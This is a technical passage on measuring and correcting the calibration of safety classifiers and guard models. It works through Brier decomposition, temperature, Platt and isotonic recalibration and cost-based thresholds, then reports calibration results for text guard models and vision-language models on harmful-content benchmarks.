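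The Brier score mixes calibration with discrimination, but simple algebra separates the two. Group the items that share a score, and let fₖ be the score of group k, oₖ its share of harmful items, nₖ its size and o the overall base rate. Within a group, the average squared error is (fₖ − oₖ)² + oₖ(1 − oₖ). The average of the second term over all groups equals the variance of the labels, o(1 − o), minus the variance of oₖ between groups. Putting these together gives

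Brier = Σₖ (nₖ/n)(fₖ − oₖ)² − Σₖ (nₖ/n)(oₖ − o)² + o(1 − o).

The first sum measures calibration error. Forecasters call it reliability, which is confusing because a lower value is better. The second sum is resolution, which is large when the groups differ widely in how many harmful items they contain. The last term is uncertainty, which depends only on the base rate. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026) gives the same decomposition in terms of expectations and variances.

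Of the 200 items in the discussion of calibration above, the classifier scored 100 at 0.9, and 80 of those were harmful. It scored the other 100 at 0.1, and none of those were harmful. Each group's score is 0.1 above the share that was harmful, so the calibration term is 0.1², or 0.01. The base rate is 0.4 and the groups' harmful shares are 0.8 and 0, so resolution is 0.16 and uncertainty is 0.24. The Brier score is 0.01 − 0.16 + 0.24, or 0.09.

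Resolution resembles AUROC but ignores whether the higher scores go to harmful or benign items. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) gives the example of a classifier that scores every harmful item 0 and every benign item 1. It has the highest possible resolution but an AUROC of 0. Its calibration term is 1, the worst possible, so the total still reflects the error.

The formula also fails when every item has its own score, as in the ten-prompt example. Each group then contains one prompt, so resolution equals uncertainty however poor the ranking is. Isotonic regression, a standard recalibration method, can avoid this problem.

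### Temperature scaling and Platt scaling

Recalibration leaves the classifier alone and adjusts its scores with a function fitted on labelled examples that the classifier did not see in training. Temperature scaling fits a single number, the temperature T. For two labels it works on the logit z = ln(p / (1 − p)), which for the two-token score is the difference u − s:

p_T = 1 / (1 + exp(−z / T)).

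A temperature above 1 moves scores towards 0.5, and one below 1 moves them towards 0 or 1. With T = 2, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.75 and a score of 0.1 becomes 0.25, while 0.5 does not change. Practitioners usually choose the T that gives the lowest NLL on the calibration set.

Because T is positive, temperature scaling is strictly increasing and leaves AUROC and AUPRC unchanged. It also leaves verdicts at a threshold of 0.5 unchanged. Hu fitted one temperature to each of six general-purpose models used as moderators, which cut their ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 without changing any verdicts.

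Temperature scaling preserves the order of prompts when there are two labels, but can change it when there are three. Suppose a guard model chooses between "unsafe", "safe" and "unsure". It gives one prompt probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, and another 0.48, 0.26 and 0.26, so the first prompt ranks higher on "unsafe". With T = 0.5, the first prompt's probability of "unsafe" becomes 0.51 and the second's becomes 0.63, which reverses the order. Both prompts keep "unsafe" as their most likely label, because temperature scaling never changes the most likely label, however many labels there are.

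Temperature scaling needs a calibration set on which the classifier makes some errors. Mattei and Loureiro prove that if it makes none, the negative log-likelihood keeps falling as the temperature T approaches zero, so the fit drives every score to 0 or 1. This could easily happen with a strong guard model and a small calibration set. Mattei and Loureiro suggest keeping T at or above 1 so that the correction can never make the model more confident.

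A single temperature also can't repair scores that lean to one side. All ten halved scores are below 0.5, and they remain below 0.5 at any temperature. Platt scaling adds a second number that can shift them:

q = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × z + b))).

Temperature scaling is the special case with a = 1/T and b = 0. The usual fit minimises NLL, and b then makes the mean corrected score match the share of harmful items in the calibration set. This correction may change verdicts at the 0.5 threshold, but it doesn't change the AUROC if a is positive. A negative a would reverse the ranking and suggest that somebody had swapped the labels.

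### Isotonic regression and the ROC curve

Platt scaling assumes an S-shaped relationship between logits and probabilities. Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower chance of harm, and fits the non-decreasing function of the score with the smallest squared error. The pool adjacent violators algorithm computes this function. It sorts the items by score and gives each harmful item a probability of 1 and each benign item a probability of 0. Wherever a group has a lower probability than the lower-scoring group next to it, the algorithm merges the two and assigns the merged group the average over all its items, repeating until no such pair remains.

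The ten prompts, ordered from lowest score to highest, have the labels 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1. The harmful prompt at 0.30 scores below the benign one at 0.40, so they merge at 1/2. The prompts at 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80 merge at 2/3. The three lowest prompts stay at 0 and the two highest at 1, which leaves four different scores instead of ten.

Merging creates ties, which can change the AUROC. The benign prompt at 0.80 used to outscore the harmful ones at 0.60 and 0.70 but now ties with them, which adds one to the pair count. The tie between the prompts at 0.30 and 0.40 adds a half. The count rises from 21 to 22.5 out of 25, and the AUROC rises from 0.84 to 0.90.

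Fawcett and Niculescu-Mizil (2007), in *PAV and the ROC convex hull*, proved that this is no accident. The new ROC curve is always the convex hull of the old one, the shape that a string would take if stretched over the top of the curve. In the example the hull runs from (0, 0) up to (0, 0.4), then in straight lines to (0.2, 0.8), (0.4, 1) and (1, 1), and the area below it is 0.90. Each straight piece corresponds to one group of merged items, and its slope gives the group's probability:

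probability = slope × r / (1 + slope × r),

where r is the number of harmful items divided by the number of benign ones. Here r is 1. The piece with slope 2 gives 2/3, the piece with slope 1 gives 1/2, and the flat piece gives 0.

A different curve shows why. It plots the number of harmful items so far against the number of all items so far, going from the lowest score to the highest. *Merge Hulls Without Copying Vertices* (2026) sets out the classical result that the isotonic probabilities are the slopes of this plot's lower convex hull. In the example, the hull is flat for three items, rises by 1/2 per item for two, by 2/3 for three, and by 1 for the last two. Berta and colleagues show that rescaling the axes turns this plot into the ROC curve, flipped left to right, and this change preserves the hull.

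The AUC rises to 0.90 because the fit used the labels of the same ten prompts, so the rise doesn't mean the classifier improved. On new prompts, the ties can lower the AUC. A harmful prompt at 0.78 and a benign one at 0.62 were in the right order before the fit, but now both get 2/3 and the pair counts half. The fit also gives some prompts scores of exactly 0 or 1, so a single new harmful prompt with a raw score of 0.15 would get 0 and make the NLL infinite. Berta and colleagues smooth the group averages to avoid this. Ties among the highest scores also limit the choice of threshold, so an operator who needs a very low FPR may do better to set the threshold on the raw scores.

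Rossellini, Barber and colleagues (2026), in *An analysis of binary isotonic regression*, prove that the ECE of isotonic regression on new data from the same source shrinks towards zero as the calibration set grows, whatever the distribution of the scores. No such guarantee is possible for Platt scaling, because it gives every distinct score a distinct probability and so never forms groups of items whose frequencies could be checked. Platt scaling may still do as well in practice, and the guarantee for isotonic regression is weak for small calibration sets. Ignoring a logarithmic factor, halving the bound on ECE takes 64 times as many examples.

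The isotonic fit also gives a way to split the Brier score when every score is different. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) measures miscalibration as the amount by which isotonic regression lowers the Brier score, and discrimination as the amount by which the recalibrated scores improve on the Brier score of a constant forecast at the base rate. For the ten prompts, the recalibrated Brier score is 0.117 and the constant forecast's is 0.250, so discrimination is 0.133. Halving the scores raises miscalibration, which AUROC does not measure, from 0.045 to 0.129. Discrimination stays at 0.133 because the isotonic fit uses only the order of the scores.

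### Setting a threshold from costs

Calibrated probabilities let an operator calculate the best threshold directly. Let C_FP be the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a miss. If an item has probability p of being harmful, flagging it costs (1 − p) × C_FP on average, and letting it through costs p × C_FN. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, states the general rule of choosing the option with the lower expected cost, which here means flagging when

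p ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

The threshold is 1 / (1 + 9), or 0.1, if a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, and 0.5 if the two are equally bad. The general formula is 1 / (1 + λ), where λ is the same as in Hu's cost formula.

The rule relies on p being a real probability. When a miss counts nine times as much as a false alarm, a threshold of 0.1 on the original scores flags nine of the ten prompts, four of them benign, for a loss of 4. On the isotonic scores it flags seven, two of them benign, for a loss of 2, the lowest any threshold can achieve. The halved scores happen to give a loss of 3 here, but when both errors count equally and the threshold is 0.5, they miss all five harmful prompts, for a loss of 5 instead of 2. *On the Interpretability of Conditional Probability Estimates in the Agnostic Setting* (2015) proves that, on the data used for the fit, isotonic scores never give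 a higher loss at the rule's threshold than the scores they replace.

An operator with labelled data could instead try every threshold and keep the one whose errors do the least total harm, even if the scores are uncalibrated. But that threshold is chosen for one particular weighting of misses against false alarms. With calibrated scores, an operator can use a threshold of 0.5 for insults and 0.01 for requests about biological weapons, where a miss might be 99 times as bad as a false alarm, and can change either threshold without another search. This requires calibration within each category, which a good overall ECE does not establish.

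The probability p depends on the base rate, even though the threshold does not. A classifier calibrated on a balanced benchmark gives probabilities that are correct for traffic that is half harmful. If only the proportion of harmful items changes, the probabilities can be corrected by multiplying the odds, p / (1 − p), by the new ratio of harmful to benign items and dividing by the old one. For example, a prompt with a score of 0.9 has odds of 9. In traffic with a base rate of 1%, the odds become 9/99, and the probability is about 0.08. An operator who flags at 0.1 should therefore let the prompt through. The correction is strictly increasing in p, so it does not change the AUROC.

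## Calibration measured on text guard models

Guard models that classify text well can still be badly calibrated. Liu and colleagues measured the ECE of nine openly available guard models on twelve public benchmarks. Hu later compared four guards with six general-purpose language models on one set of about 1,400 items. Both studies used the confidence version of ECE.

### Nine guard models on twelve benchmarks

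Six of the nine guards classify both prompts and responses. They are three generations of Meta's Llama Guard, two versions of NVIDIA's Aegis Guard, and WildGuard from the Allen Institute for AI. The other three classify only responses. Seven of the benchmarks contain prompts and four contain responses. The remaining benchmark, from the HarmBench project, has 602 jailbreak attempts (prompts designed to get past a model's safety training) and the responses they produced.

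| Average ECE | Prompts, seven sets | Jailbreak prompts | Responses, four sets | Responses to jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 0.285 | 0.693 | 0.227 | 0.308 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 0.229 | 0.596 | 0.232 | 0.244 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.161 | 0.462 | 0.240 | 0.208 |
| Aegis Guard, defensive | 0.227 | 0.404 | 0.261 | 0.215 |
| Aegis Guard, permissive | 0.220 | 0.544 | 0.194 | 0.121 |
| WildGuard | 0.144 | 0.349 | 0.188 | 0.131 |
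| HarmBench-Llama | – | – | 0.280 | 0.271 |
| HarmBench-Mistral | – | – | 0.178 | 0.198 |
| MD-Judge | – | – | 0.114 | 0.129 |

Every average ECE is above 0.10, the level at which Liu and colleagues call calibration poor. ECE also varies widely between benchmarks. WildGuard's ranges from 0.044 on SimpleSafetyTests to 0.338 on OpenAI's moderation set, and the first Llama Guard's ranges from 0.090 to 0.681.

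Some of this variation comes from the make-up of the benchmarks. Two of the prompt sets, with 100 and 239 items, contain no benign prompts, according to the appendix of Liu and colleagues. A guard that flagged every prompt with complete confidence would have an ECE of 0 on both. AUROC cannot be computed on either set, because it requires pairs of harmful and benign prompts.

The most common calibration fault in text guard models is overconfidence. On one large prompt set, Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard gave most of their verdicts a confidence between 90% and 100%. Liu and colleagues list both Aegis guards and MD-Judge as exceptions to this overconfidence.

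### Jailbreaks and unfamiliar responses

On jailbreak prompts, each guard's ECE was 1.8 to 2.9 times its average on the seven ordinary prompt sets. But on responses to jailbreaks, five of the nine guards had a lower ECE than on the four ordinary response sets. Liu and colleagues suggest that a jailbreak changes the prompt much more than it changes the response.

WildGuard had an ECE of 0.349 on the jailbreak prompts despite an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 92.8%. Overconfidence alone can't explain both figures. An F1 of 92.8% requires at least 87% of the verdicts to be right, and confidence within a bin can't exceed accuracy by more than the bin's error rate, so overconfidence can add at most 0.13 to the ECE. If both figures are correct, the rest must come from verdicts that were right more often than their confidence implied.

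Calibration also depends on which model wrote the response. Liu and colleagues split the jailbreak responses by the ten models that produced them, and the first Llama Guard's ECE ranged from 0.105 on Llama 2's responses to 0.494 on Solar's. They attribute this to training data. Meta trained Llama Guard on responses from its own models, whereas the training data for WildGuard and the two HarmBench classifiers covered a wider range of responses. These three classifiers have the lowest average ECE over the ten models, at 0.186 to 0.201, compared with 0.212 to 0.317 for the others. Each of the ten groups of responses has only 33 to 69 examples, which inflates ECE, so smaller differences between groups mean little.

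Another test suggests that some guards score a response partly by whether the prompt was harmful. Liu and colleagues took 100 benign and 100 harmful prompts and replaced every response with a single space. All of these empty responses were safe, but Llama Guard 3 gave them an average "safe" probability of 63% after benign prompts and only 16% after harmful ones.

### What recalibration repaired

Liu and colleagues then tried to correct the scores with temperature scaling, which doesn't require retraining the guards. They fitted each guard's temperature on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts whose benign items resemble harmful ones, and applied it to the other benchmarks. This barely helped on prompts. The first Llama Guard improved most, with its average ECE falling from 0.285 to 0.263, but most of that came from XSTest, without which the average falls from 0.298 to 0.291. On responses, temperature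 scaling lowered the average ECE for eight of the nine guards, by up to 0.033, but raised MD-Judge's from 0.114 to 0.145.

Contextual calibration needs no labelled data. It runs the guard on an input without content, such as a space, and treats the resulting probabilities as the guard's bias. It then divides each label's probability by that label's bias and rescales the two results to sum to one. WildGuard gives a blank prompt a 99.5% probability of being safe, so the method multiplies its odds of "unsafe" by 0.995/0.005, or 199. This raises an "unsafe" probability of 0.01 to 0.67.

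Contextual calibration multiplies the odds by a constant, which leaves the ranking and the AUROC unchanged but can change many verdicts. WildGuard's ECE fell to 0.002 and 0.001 on the two sets with only harmful prompts, as it would if the guard flagged nearly everything. On OpenAI's moderation set, where most prompts are benign, its ECE rose from 0.338 to 0.587. For the other five guards, ECE on prompts fell by 0.002 to 0.029 on average. On responses, contextual calibration worsened the ECE of seven of the nine guards.

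A third method, batch calibration, estimates a guard's bias from its average prediction over a batch of unlabelled items. That average also depends on the base rate of harmful items, and the method raised average ECE on prompts for all six guards. On SimpleSafetyTests, where every prompt is harmful, it raised WildGuard's ECE from 0.044 to 0.252.

Liu and colleagues recommend contextual calibration for prompts and temperature scaling for responses, but neither method brought any guard's average below 0.10. They add in their conference slides that a temperature works better when it is fitted on data from the same source as the data it will correct. This helps explain why Hu got much larger improvements. He fitted temperatures on a random half of his items and tested them on the other half, so both halves had the same sources and balance of harmful and benign items. An operator whose traffic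 differs from the calibration set should expect gains closer to those of Liu and colleagues.

### Safety-Flag

Hu built Safety-Flag by turning seven benchmarks into one task, in which a model answers (A) to flag an item or (B) not to flag it. The benchmarks cover harmful responses, prompts that only sound dangerous, moral judgements, jailbreaks, offensive dialogue and statements about social groups. Each contributes 198 to 200 items, about half of them harmful. All models get the same items, and the general-purpose models also get the same instructions.

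The labels come from the original benchmarks, which define harm differently. To check them, Hu had two newer language models relabel 150 items under the stated policies. The new labels agreed closely with the originals overall, with κ (agreement corrected for chance) at 0.89 and 0.87. On the items from Aegis, NVIDIA's safety dataset, κ was only 0.68 and 0.61, so some apparent errors there may be disagreements about the label.

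| Model | FPR | Miss rate | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 27.2% | 7.5% | 0.168 | 0.037 | 0.082 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.1% | 26.1% | 0.195 | 0.051 | 0.096 |
| Mistral-7B | 40.3% | 10.2% | 0.197 | 0.035 | 0.137 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 9.8% | 54.1% | 0.127 | 0.048 | 0.246 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.8% | 7.7% | 0.368 | 0.118 | 0.300 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 18.6% | 8.7% | 0.126 | 0.038 | 0.048 |
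| Llama Guard 3 | 4.8% | 34.5% | 0.155 | – | 0.094 |
| WildGuard | 13.1% | 10.9% | 0.092 | – | 0.069 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 3.8% | 50.2% | 0.178 | – | 0.174 |
| Aegis Guard | 18.7% | 16.7% | 0.076 | – | 0.083 |

(The last four rows are the guards. Their figures are averages over six benchmarks, without the moral judgements. Hu left Qwen2.5-32B out of his ranking because he ran it at mixed numerical precision.)

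The general-purpose models make opposite mistakes. Llama-3.1-8B flags 85% of benign items, while OLMo-2-7B misses 54% of harmful ones. These rates come from one particular prompt and depend partly on which answer is labelled (A) and which (B). When Hu swapped the two letters, Llama's FPR on XSTest fell from 97% to 33%. On the moral judgements, the same swap cut OLMo's miss rate on harmful items from 80% to 2% but raised its FPR from 3% to 73%. Rewording the instructions mattered less and changed the main type of error in only one of twelve comparisons.

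All six general-purpose models are overconfident. In the author's copy of the paper, Hu reports that their confidence averages 94% and their accuracy 74%. Before correction, their NLLs ranged from 0.730 to 2.441. If Hu used natural logarithms, as is usual, all six had a worse NLL than the 0.693 that results from scoring every item 0.5.

The fitted temperatures ranged from 2.7 for OLMo to 9.0 for Llama. A confidence of 0.99 falls to 0.85 at the lower temperature and to 0.62 at the higher one. Temperature scaling reduced ECE for every model, but Llama still flagged 85% of benign items.

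The guards raise fewer false alarms than the general-purpose models, which have an average FPR of 33% on the same six benchmarks, and most of the guards are better calibrated. But ShieldGemma misses half of the harmful items, largely because its policy covers only four types of harm. WildGuard and Aegis have an advantage because their training data overlap with the benchmarks of the same names. On benchmarks without known overlap, Hu reports an average ECE of 0.13 for the guards and 0.205 for the general-purpose models.

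### A low ECE can hide missed harm

OLMo has the lowest ECE of the five ranked models but also the highest miss rate. Its verdicts are right 68% of the time and its average confidence is about 80%, a smaller gap than the other four have. Its ECE is low because it is less confident, which doesn't help it catch harmful items. After temperature scaling, Mistral and Gemma have lower ECEs than OLMo.

Hu computes ECE separately for each label. Llama's ECE is 0.030 on harmful items and 0.730 on benign ones. It classifies about 92% of the harmful items correctly, so its high confidence there adds little calibration error. It classifies only about 15% of the benign items correctly, yet its average confidence on them is about 88%. OLMo has the reverse pattern, with an ECE of 0.310 on harmful items and 0.063 on benign ones.

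Even a perfectly calibrated classifier would have gaps like these within each label, but the per-label figures can still help predict the overall ECE when harmful items are rare. If only 1% of items were harmful, benign items would carry almost all the weight in the overall ECE. Assuming the scores within each label stayed the same, Llama's ECE would rise from 0.368 to about 0.72, and OLMo's would fall from 0.127 to about 0.06. OLMo would look very well calibrated but would still miss more than half of the harmful items.

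### Choosing which verdicts to review

Many operators can send doubtful items to human reviewers, so it is useful to know whether a model's errors are among its least confident verdicts. A risk-coverage curve measures this. Coverage is the share of items that the model decides alone, starting with its most confident verdicts, and selective risk is the error rate among them. The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage, and lower is better.

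On the ten prompts from the AUROC example, the classifier makes two errors at a threshold of 0.5, with confidences of 0.80 and 0.70. Its four most confident verdicts are right, so selective risk is 0 at 40% coverage. The risk rises to 0.25 at 80% coverage, when both errors are included, and is 0.20 when the classifier decides all ten prompts. Averaging selective risk over the ten coverage levels, with ties split evenly, gives an AURC of 0.115. The AURC would be 0.031 if the two errors had the lowest confidence, and about 0.20 if the order were random.

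Unlike AUROC, AURC depends on the verdicts. Halving the ten scores leaves the AUROC at 0.84, but the classifier then passes all five harmful prompts, some with high confidence, and the AURC rises to 0.253. Temperature scaling changes neither measure here, because it also keeps the verdicts in the same order of confidence.

For the six general-purpose models, Hu reports an average error rate of 26% across all verdicts and 15% once the less confident half is set aside for review. Gemma's rate falls from 17.3% to 8.4%, while OLMo's falls only from 32.2% to 24.7%. AURC alone doesn't measure this benefit well, because it also rises with the number of errors. Llama has a worse AURC than OLMo, for example, but reviewing the less confident half of its verdicts removes a larger share of its errors. Hu therefore also compares each model with random review, which leaves the expected error rate unchanged.

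A confidence score can be better calibrated and still be worse for choosing what to review. For all six models, the confidence stated on a scale from 1 to 10 has a lower ECE than the token probability but a higher AURC. OLMo's stated confidence has an ECE of 0.040 and an AURC of 0.305, compared with 0.127 and 0.246 for its token probability. An operator who can fit a temperature would do better to use the token probabilities, since recalibration can lower their ECE but can't improve the order of the stated confidences.

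### Rare harm and small samples

AURC and accuracy weight misses and false alarms equally, and half of Safety-Flag's items are harmful. Hu therefore applies his cost formula with different base rates and concludes that OLMo is the best choice when at most 5% of content is harmful. But he compares OLMo only with other models, not with a filter that never flags anything. At a base rate of 5%, with both errors weighted equally, that filter's cost is 0.05, compared with 0.120 for OLMo and 0.181 for Qwen2.5-32B.

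At the same base rate, OLMo is never the best choice among OLMo, Qwen2.5-32B and never flagging, however heavily misses are weighted. OLMo has a lower expected loss than never flagging only once a miss counts as much as 4.1 false alarms, but Qwen2.5-32B has a lower expected loss than OLMo from 3.7 onward. The gap between these thresholds is small enough that sampling error could reverse the result.

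With about 100 benign items per benchmark, an FPR of 1% is one false positive, so Safety-Flag can't test the strict thresholds that many operators use. A miss rate near 50% on one benchmark has a 95% interval of about ten percentage points either way. The F1 rankings stayed the same when Hu halved the number of items, but this doesn't show that they would hold for other kinds of content. All the items are in English and require only a yes-or-no verdict.

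Neither study reports AUROC or AUPRC, so they don't directly compare ranking with calibration. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) measured both on newer guards in *Safety Reconstructed*. Qwen3Guard had the best average AUPRC, 0.941, and an ECE of 0.138. They also counted wrong verdicts given with more than 90% confidence, because averaging can hide these in the ECE. Qwen3Guard had substantially more of them than the team's own guard.

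Most of the models in the two calibration studies date from 2024 or earlier, so their exact ECEs are weak evidence about current guards. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports that training guards to give paraphrases similar scores also improved their calibration. Reasoning before the verdict may worsen calibration. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), a guard that returned only a label had an ECE of 0.043, which temperature scaling reduced to 0.015. A reasoning guard gave 99.8% of its scores at 0 or 1. Temperature scaling cannot separate tied scores, so an operator of the reasoning guard has almost no room to adjust the threshold.

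## Vision-language models: unstable scores behind the ranking

The Hateful Memes Challenge, a competition that Facebook launched in 2020, used AUROC as its main measure of how well classifiers detect hate speech in memes. The task is hard because a harmless caption and a harmless picture can be hateful together. In a mild example from *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (Kiela, Firooz et al., 2020), "love the way you smell today" is pleasant over a picture of roses and mean over a picture of a skunk. The dataset's 10,000 memes include many near-copies of hateful memes in which a new picture or caption makes the meme benign, so a classifier that uses only the text or only the image does badly.

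Kiela and colleagues justify AUROC only by citing an earlier paper on the measure. AUROC suits a competition because organisers can compare entries without fixing a threshold. Kiela and colleagues also asked entrants to report accuracy, which is easier to interpret and makes sense on a test set that is half hateful. The two measures can rank models differently. Of the baselines, ViLBERT CC had a higher AUROC than MMBT-Region (0.745 against 0.738) but a lower accuracy (65.9% against 67.7%), though the accuracies varied by more than a point between training runs. The third-placed entry in the competition, described in Velioglu and Rose (2020), had an AUROC of 0.811 and an accuracy of 76.5%.

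Later work on image classifiers evaluated their verdicts instead. In *UnsafeBench*, Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) labelled about 10,000 photographs and AI-generated images using the 11 categories of OpenAI's content policy for its image generator. They compared five conventional image classifiers and three vision-language models by F1. GPT-4V had the highest overall score, 0.71. Most of the conventional classifiers covered only a few of the categories.

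An F1 score describes one operating point, so a low score can come from either poor ranking or a badly placed threshold. In a test of hateful image detection, GPT-4V flagged 86% of the harmful images and 43% of the benign ones. Q16, a conventional classifier, flagged 69% and 17%. Q16 had the higher F1 (0.53 against 0.42), but GPT-4V might have matched it at a stricter threshold.

GPT-4V's F1 also depended on the prompt. It was 0.61 when the prompt asked only for "safe" or "unsafe", and 0.68 or 0.71 when the prompt defined unsafe content. Those prompts gave the model different information, so some change is reasonable. A change would be more worrying if the prompts differed only in wording.

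### One question in fifteen wordings

Weng and colleagues tested this on seven open-weight vision-language models with 4 to 30 billion parameters. They used the 2,037 test images from UnsafeBench and 4,031 image-request pairs from HoliSafe-Bench. According to *Reading, Not Manipulating* (2026), HoliSafe labels the image, the text and their combination separately. A safe image and a safe text can be unsafe together, and Weng and colleagues used the label for the combination.

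All 15 prompts asked for U or S as the first token. Five allowed nothing after the label, five allowed a short explanation, and five allowed a formatted addition such as a reason in parentheses. The score was the softmax over these two tokens, which the model produces before it writes any explanation.

The standard deviation of an item's 15 scores averaged between 0.16 and 0.30, depending on the model and benchmark. An item that scores 0.2 with half of the prompts and 0.8 with the other half has a standard deviation of 0.3. At a threshold of 0.5, whether the system blocks that item depends on the prompt's wording. Differences between prompts with the same output format accounted for 87% of the variance, so the format was not the main cause.

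Items with unstable scores were also misclassified more often. Verdicts were wrong 13% to 40% of the time in the most stable tenth of items, compared with 44% to 53% in the least stable tenth. Some of this difference arises because conflicting verdicts cannot all be right. If nine prompts produce a harmful verdict and six a benign one, at least six verdicts must be wrong, whatever the label. The entropy of the averaged score was usually a better guide than instability to which verdicts need human review. It left the lowest error rate among the remaining verdicts in 11 of the 14 combinations of model and benchmark, while the standard deviation did so in only two.

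The individual scores were badly overconfident. For each combination, Weng and colleagues took the prompt with the median NLL and found that its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 17.5 to 33.7 percentage points. On UnsafeBench, Gemma 3 was right 74.9% of the time, but its average confidence was 99.1%, and 94.5% of its errors had a confidence above 0.9. An operator who sent only low-confidence verdicts to reviewers would have missed nearly all of these errors.

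The next table compares the median prompt on UnsafeBench with the average of all 15 scores. (The median is taken separately for each measure, so it can come from a different prompt in each column.)

| Model | AUROC, median prompt | AUROC, average score | NLL, median prompt | NLL, average score | ECE, median prompt | ECE, average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.754 | 0.762 | 1.866 | 0.689 | 0.262 | 0.123 |
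| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.774 | 0.766 | 1.505 | 0.623 | 0.232 | 0.125 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 0.766 | 0.763 | 0.811 | 0.623 | 0.173 | 0.120 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.781 | 0.790 | 0.934 | 0.566 | 0.193 | 0.086 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.792 | 0.780 | 2.468 | 0.654 | 0.259 | 0.129 |
| MiniCPM-V 4.5 | 0.698 | 0.761 | 0.786 | 0.608 | 0.214 | 0.119 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.652 | 0.708 | 0.863 | 0.607 | 0.234 | 0.061 |

With a typical prompt, Gemma has the highest AUROC of the seven models and by far the worst NLL. A developer who chose a model by AUROC alone would pick Gemma and get the least trustworthy probabilities.

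### Averaging the prompts

Averaging scores across prompts needs no labelled data and lowers NLL. Because the logarithm is concave, the NLL of the average score can never exceed the average NLL of the separate prompts (Jensen's inequality). For example, if a harmful image scores 0.01 with one prompt and 0.99 with another, the penalties are 4.6 and 0.01, which average 2.3. The average score is 0.5, which has a penalty of only 0.69.

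The average beat the best single prompt in 13 of the 14 combinations, even though Weng and colleagues picked that prompt using the test labels. The inequality doesn't guarantee this result. For ECE, the average beat the best single prompt in 10 combinations.

Ranking improved much less. The average is not an increasing function of any one prompt's score, so it can reorder items and make the ranking better or worse. The average had a higher AUROC than the median prompt in nine combinations and a higher AUPRC in 13. Gemma's ranking on HoliSafe got worse, with AUROC falling from 0.725 to 0.688 and AUPRC from 0.654 to 0.590, while its NLL improved from 3.264 to 0.902.

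Across the seven models, the average score had an AUPRC of 0.66 on UnsafeBench and 0.64 on HoliSafe. Chance level is 0.38 on UnsafeBench and 0.43 on HoliSafe, so the ranking was worse on HoliSafe by more than the 0.02 drop suggests. AUROC fell from 0.761 on UnsafeBench to 0.700 on HoliSafe.

The drawback is that the model has to process each item 15 times. Smaller sets of prompts give much of the benefit. Three prompts typically achieved 60% of the reduction in NLL, and seven achieved 83%.

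### Choosing and calibrating one prompt

An operator who uses labelled examples to choose the prompt with the lowest NLL may get one that ranks images badly. On UnsafeBench's training images, the prompt with the lowest NLL had an AUROC of 0.432 for Qwen3-VL-8B and 0.366 for Gemma, so it tended to score benign images higher than harmful ones.

This prompt won because the model was less confident in its mistakes. With it, Qwen3-VL-8B gave the wrong verdict on 58.7% of the training images, compared with 30.8% for a median prompt. But only 28.9% of those errors had a confidence above 0.9, compared with 70.6% for the median prompt.

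Calibrating each prompt before comparing them avoids this. Weng and colleagues combined each of the 15 prompts with temperature scaling, Platt scaling, isotonic regression or no correction, and chose the combination with the lowest cross-validated NLL on the 8,109 training images. The prompt chosen for Qwen3-VL-8B tied for the highest training AUROC of the 15 (0.779), and the one chosen for Gemma had the highest (0.785). Once calibration has removed most of the overconfidence, the remaining differences in NLL come mostly from discrimination.

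They calibrated the average score in the same way, then applied both fitted scores, unchanged, to the two benchmarks. The table gives averages over the seven models.

| Score | NLL, UnsafeBench | ECE, UnsafeBench | AUROC, UnsafeBench | NLL, HoliSafe | ECE, HoliSafe | AUROC, HoliSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median prompt | 1.319 | 0.224 | 0.745 | 1.753 | 0.281 | 0.698 |
| Average of 15 prompts | 0.624 | 0.109 | 0.761 | 0.743 | 0.163 | 0.700 |
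| One calibrated prompt | 0.546 | 0.042 | – | 0.680 | 0.133 | – |
| Calibrated average | 0.566 | 0.049 | 0.761 | 0.651 | 0.097 | 0.700 |
| Constant score of 0.403 | 0.666 | 0.022 | 0.500 | 0.685 | 0.026 | 0.500 |

(Weng and colleagues report no test AUROC for the one calibrated prompt. The calibrated average has the same AUROC as the uncalibrated one because all seven models got Platt scaling with a positive slope.)

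On UnsafeBench, the source of the labels, one calibrated prompt had a lower NLL than the calibrated average for all seven models and needed only one query per image. On HoliSafe, the calibrated average had the lower NLL for six of the seven. The HoliSafe result is less firm, because the 95% intervals for the difference excluded zero for only four models there, compared with six on UnsafeBench, and Gemma alone accounts for about half of the average HoliSafe gap.

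Averaging over many wordings may protect against choosing a prompt that happens to suit one dataset, but the experiment can't confirm this because the move to HoliSafe also changed the images, added requests, and altered the prompts to mention them. A model can also rank HoliSafe items without much use of the picture. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.914 from the request alone on 1,400 HoliSafe cases. A second outside benchmark would help show whether the reversal is general.

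If an operator's traffic resembles the labelled data, one calibrated prompt is the better choice and takes less compute. If the traffic is likely to differ, these results give some reason to use the average despite the extra compute.

### A constant score with a low ECE

The last row of the table is a constant score of 0.403 for every item, which requires no model and equals the share of harmful images in UnsafeBench's training set. The constant's ECE is the distance between 0.403 and the base rate of the test set, which was 0.381 on UnsafeBench and 0.430 on HoliSafe. Its average ECE is therefore lower than that of any other score in the table, on both benchmarks, even though its AUROC is 0.5.

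A good NLL is harder to achieve with a constant score, yet many of the models' scores still did worse than a constant. The median prompt had a higher NLL than a constant of 0.5 in all 14 combinations of model and benchmark, and even the best prompt had a higher NLL in eight. The uncalibrated average had a lower NLL than a constant of 0.403 for six of the seven models on UnsafeBench but for only two on HoliSafe.

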